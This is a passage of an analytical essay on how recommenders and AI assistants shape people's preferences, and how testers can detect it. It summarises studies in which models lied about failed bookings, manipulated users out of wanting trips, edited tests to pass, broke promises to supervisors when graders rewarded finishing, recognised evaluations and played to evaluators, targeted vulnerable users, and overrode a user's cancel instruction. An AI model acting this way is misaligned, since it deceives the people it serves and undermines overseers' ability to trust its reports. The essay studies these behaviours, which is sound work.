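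Leaving these choices to the company that runs the recommender would be unwise. If the company used each year's recommender as the next year's baseline, a limit of 10 points would allow 50 points of change in five years. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline, but would struggle to find one limit that suited both a viewer who wants to broaden her tastes and one who wants to be left alone.

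Users could set their own limits, although the recommender might influence their meta-preferences too. It might be reasonable for an outside body to set the baseline and the method of measurement. Users could then choose their limits early and revise them only after a few weeks away from the recommendations.

Recent work also examines what users can do without the company's cooperation. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that recommendations influence them and decide how much to consume. They compare users who consume a fixed amount with users who cut down over time, either steadily or by adjusting as they go. Their analysis and numerical experiments indicate that cutting down can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion while users still get some benefit from the site. *Reactive Users vs. Social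 Recommender Systems* (2025) studies the same question in social networks where some users deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their innate preferences.

This gives users a defence even when a company refuses to change its objective. But it works best for people who notice the influence and dislike how it is changing them. A viewer who shifts gradually towards clips may never see a reason to cut down on them.

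### A tutor, a therapist and a video feed

No single objective suits every system, because people want different kinds of influence from different systems. A tutor, for example, is supposed to change its pupils. Constrained real-time reward would forbid teaching that altered what a pupil wanted to study, and real-time reward would favour whatever lessons she enjoyed at the time. Privileged reward is a better choice, because teachers, parents and pupils can often agree on what she should learn, and an outside examiner can check whether she has learned it. ParetoUD may also allow a tutor to change a pupil considerably, since nearly every version of her would rather be able to read than not. Training also needs separate safeguards for her interests and her reliance on the tutor, perhaps with the influence of a good human tutor as the baseline.

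Therapy is harder because the patient's present judgement may be part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If trained on initial reward, the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. If trained on real-time reward, it might soothe him instead. Under final reward, any change that left him content would count as a success. Under ParetoUD, the version of Charlie who values his unhealthy habits could veto treatment.

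The therapy chatbot could instead work towards goals that Charlie has agreed with a human clinician, and the two of them could review those goals without the chatbot. This is a form of privileged reward, but the chosen preferences can be corrected. Limits on the chatbot's influence should then use competent human therapy as the baseline, since a baseline of no treatment would count recovery as excessive change. Charlie and the clinician may still disagree about his goals, and the disagreement should not be settled by rewarding the chatbot for whichever answer is easier to produce.

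Most people who open a video feed have not asked for their tastes to be changed, and the company has much to gain from changing them. A path-specific objective suits this case best, with a default policy that the company did not choose for its own benefit. This objective can still let the recommender earn loyalty by finding better videos. Accurate recommendations may still narrow people's tastes, so the feed also needs a limit on how much each viewer's tastes change, to the extent that this can be estimated. But viewers who want to discover new music should be able to ask for more influence and turn it off again.

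## Testing whether a system serves preferences or shapes them

A company may say that it has trained its recommender to leave people's tastes alone. A viewer who gets plenty of clips and likes them can't tell whether this is true. Someone with access to the system and to some of its users can check in four steps:

1. Measure what people prefer before and after they use the system, and do the same for a comparison group that does not use it.
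2. Guarantee the change of preference that the system may be aiming at, and see whether it still pushes for that change.
3. Hold people's preferences where they would have been without the system's influence, and see whether its score falls.
4. Ask people about the change itself, both beforehand and afterwards.

All four are needed because a recommender can change tastes without aiming to, try to change them and fail, or change them in ways people welcome.

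### Measuring preferences before and after

Suppose a streaming site gives half of its new subscribers the recommender and the other half an alphabetical catalogue. Researchers offer everyone the same choice of twenty programmes at the start and again after six months. The share who choose documentaries falls from 70% to 45% among people with the recommender, and from 70% to 62% among those with the catalogue. Tastes would have shifted by 8 points anyway, so the recommender accounts for about 17 points of the 25-point fall.

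Offering people programmes works better than asking what kinds they like, because people use the same words for different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A viewer could say "good documentaries" both times and mean something different the second time.

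Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and rank them again. The evidence gave no company a clear advantage, and the chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. For an independently chosen half, it matched its manner of speaking to each participant's personality.

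Personal arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching people's manner of speaking raised the share from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The experiment had no control group that didn't talk to the chatbot, so it can show what personal arguments add to a conversation but not the conversation's full effect. For example, people became more confident in their rankings whichever version they talked to. The chatbot may have reassured them, or a second look at the companies may have been enough. When all the groups in an experiment change in the same way, we should check whether any of them avoided the influence altogether.

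The design contains a partial remedy. The chatbot argued for each of the six possible rankings equally often, whatever the participant had chosen. If people had changed their minds only for their own reasons, their moves towards and away from its ranking would have roughly cancelled out. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved, for a maximum of 4. On average, people ended up 0.98 closer to the chatbot's ranking when it used no personal arguments and 1.48 closer when it did. So the chatbot drew people towards whatever it recommended, even when it knew little about them.

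A company can test this better by keeping some new subscribers on the plain catalogue for a few months. These subscribers may still hear about clips from friends who use the recommender. If so, their tastes will drift in the same direction as the users' tastes, and most among those who know many users. Assigning whole households or towns to one version reduces this problem but does not remove it.

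A new ranking may also reflect new beliefs rather than new wants. An investor who decides that a company is riskier than she thought may rank it lower while still wanting a safe return. Personal arguments had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company, which is another reason not to treat the changed rankings as a deep change in what they wanted.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

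To find out what a system is aiming at, we need to see how it responds when its efforts are no longer necessary. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's own model of the world, and add a behavioural definition that an outsider can apply. The tester guarantees an outcome, and if the agent then changes its behaviour, it had intended to cause that outcome. The two definitions agree if the agent always does what scores best, however the tester alters its surroundings, and departs from its default behaviour only when this earns a strictly higher score.

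Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioural definition with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, the agent had never intended to get the coin, even though in training it got one whenever it reached the end. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin, so by the same definition they had intended to get it.

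Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get him to seek help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if he had mentioned an apple.

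A third test gave an unreliable result. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. The researchers admit that this may be a false attribution. GPT-4 may not have identified the text as instructions for making an explosive until the extra sentence named C-4. Or it may have identified them from the start, and the extra sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

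Results like this suggest that the guarantee may have changed something besides the outcome. We can test this by adding a sentence that mentions the same subject without guaranteeing anything, such as "The user once read a novel about C-4." If GPT-4 refuses then too, the mention of C-4 explains the refusal. The apple played a similar role in the banana test.

To apply the definition to the documentary case, a tester could use a simulated viewer who will come to prefer clips next month whatever the recommender does. The tester can state this in a language model's instructions, but an ordinary recommender would need further training to learn it. If the recommender had been pushing clips to change her taste, it no longer has a reason to push them. It may continue anyway if pushing and not pushing now earn the same score, so the tester should slightly lower the score for pushing. The tester should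 look only at the month before her taste changes, because after that, showing her clips gives her what she likes.

A recommender that keeps pushing clips despite the drawbacks may have some other aim, or it may be repeating what worked in training. Either way, it can change the tastes of real viewers, so this test can't rule out that it shapes preferences.

### Finding out whose approval a system seeks

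These were early demonstrations, and newer models may recognise such a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do what users and developers want or what earns reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both motives lead to the same behaviour. When the researchers' prompts described a conflict between the grader and the users, some models decided it was a test and chose whatever they thought the evaluators hoped to see.

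The researchers therefore changed what the models believed before giving them any task. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals about what the grader and another party preferred, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents might say that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double, while the other copy's said the reverse. The documents avoided describing how AI systems behave, so that the models would not simply imitate that behaviour.

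If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses single quotation marks, the result is

R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single).

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The test must contrast two parties' preferences, because when an earlier version changed only one party's preference, the models inferred that the others agreed. For example, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

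To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had been less effective. A more independent check used a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems. That copy had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

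Højmark and colleagues then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete its work only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned the reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

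The late version's honesty therefore depended mainly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who wants an honest assistant might be satisfied with this model for years, but the model would be honest because the grader happened to reward honesty, not because she wanted it to be.

When approval comes from the person herself, through clicks or ratings, a system can also seek it by changing what she approves of. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, and their models had no opportunity to change the grader's preferences. Their results show that training can produce a motive to seek approval, but not that this motive leads a system to shape people's preferences.

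The figures for o3 come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and they do not cover models that have had safety training. A low result would also be hard to interpret, because a model may fail to recall the documents during a task. Future models might also notice that someone had implanted their beliefs.

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model instead. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal activity representing the grader in Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. Steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the model was using what it had learned about the grader to earn reward.

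### Holding preferences still

The next step is to ask how well a system would score if it could not change what people want. To find out in a simulation, the tester can hold every user's preferences at the baseline, as a path-specific objective does, and recalculate the score.

To estimate how viewers would respond if their tastes hadn't changed, a company could recruit people who have never used its site and whose tastes match those its viewers had when they joined. If long-standing viewers enjoy the current recommendations and the newcomers don't, the site's success probably depends on having changed its viewers. The comparison depends on how closely the two groups match, and two people who both prefer documentaries may still differ in how easily they get bored.

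A 2024 study by Williams and Carroll shows what this step could catch. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

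The researchers then used another model to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from booking. Because it could not provide the trip, it tried to make users want it less. If the tester held users' desire for the trip fixed, casting doubt on the trip would no longer be a good way to earn high ratings, because users would still want their tickets.

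Such results depend on how the designers expect people to react. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that anyone who tried it would have a good experience and might then rate the assistant more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, though Williams and Carroll call this set-up unrealistic.

If a result depends on an assumption like this, either it will disappear when the designers change the assumption, or the simulated users will behave unlike real ones. Testers can run the simulation under several assumptions, trust the results that hold under all of them, and check a few harmless predictions on volunteers. Williams and Carroll found similar behaviour when they trained larger models, but that does not make the simulated users more realistic.

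Critics of the finding that a model can target a vulnerable 2% of users objected that the researchers had practically told the model who was gullible by including this in the users' background information. Carroll, who replied online as micahcarroll, agreed that this was a poor design choice, but reported that in further experiments the models still identified exploitable users without such a label. He also thinks the main lesson holds even if only a small minority of real people give feedback that rewards harmful behaviour.

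A before-and-after trial could easily miss such targeting. Even with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2 points, which is as large as the effect of changing every vulnerable user's tastes. Public benchmarks also failed to detect the targeting when only 2% of users were exploitable. The trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Testers would have to recruit vulnerable people separately or read what the system says to different kinds of users.

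### Judging real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025, rather than using simulated users. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

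About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude had drafted for a partner or relative and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

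The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so two people rating at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. Small error rates can also greatly inflate the counts for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 cases it found would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

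Even a perfectly accurate classifier would need a standard for which judgements are a person's own. Sharma and colleagues take values to be deep principles that each person has to discover for herself. Their classifier therefore flags conversations in which a user regularly asks Claude for moral verdicts and gets them, but not those in which Claude helps her clarify her values. But someone may have decided to rely on advice after careful thought convinced her that her own judgement was poor. On a structural account, that reliance could be entirely her own. The researchers agree that deference is not disempowering in itself, but one transcript will seldom show why a person defers.

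If the results depend too much on the chosen standard, classifiers based on different accounts of authenticity will disagree about the same conversations. People whose conversations get a bad rating may also be able to explain what the classifier misunderstood. Researchers could report the range of rates that several standards give, and ask consenting users to judge their own conversations some weeks later. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the classifier, so others can replace the standard and see how much the results change.

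### Asking people about the change

Users' ordinary ratings are a poor guide to whether a system serves their preferences or shapes them. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of distorted value judgements or actions, partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases and so tended to select people who were already unhappy.

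A developer who trained an assistant directly on these ratings might therefore reward it for disempowering people. The researchers also tested the kind of model developers use in training to predict which answers people would prefer. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers this model scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or raise it much.

Asking people how much a chatbot influenced them can reveal effects that a company would miss if it asked only about the quality of the advice. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who heard personal arguments felt more influenced by the chatbot than other participants did, but did not rate it detectably more or less correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. People whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's moved further towards it, yet judged its advice less correct.

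We should therefore ask the viewer about the change itself, both before she uses the site and six months later. The first time, we ask whether she would mind coming to prefer clips over those six months, and whether she would mind if the recommender caused this by showing her a few more each week. If she accepts the change both times, we have good reason to accept it too, and if she objects both times, her complaint is clear. If she agreed beforehand but later regrets it, she may not have known what she was agreeing to.

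A viewer who objected beforehand but approves now is a difficult case. She may have learned something about herself, or the recommender may have changed her standards along with her taste. To find out whether it induced her approval, we can measure approval the same way we measure preferences. Suppose 20% of new subscribers approve of gradual exposure to clips, and after six months 60% of those with the recommender approve, while the comparison group is still at 20%. The recommender would have produced most of the approval that its owners might cite in its defence.

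This would not prove the approval mistaken, since people who learned to love string quartets also think better of music lessons than people who never had any. We can explain to the viewer how the recommender worked and what the company gained, then ask her again after a few weeks away from the site. If her approval fades, it was poor evidence that the change was good for her. Lasting approval is better evidence but not conclusive, because a sufficiently thorough influence would last too.

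Her earlier answers should not always prevail. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes assistants that use what they have learned about someone to override what she now asks for. In an experiment with 360 participants, one version of the assistant wrote a letter requesting a suspension when the instruction was to cancel. Three-quarters of the people who received this letter sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The assistant had written a letter, but not one that carried out the decision to cancel. When other versions openly resisted the instruction, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent did carry out that decision.

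A tester should therefore include viewers whose tastes have changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If a friend talks a viewer out of documentaries and she starts asking for clips, a recommender that serves her preferences will show her clips, even if she said when she joined that she preferred documentaries.
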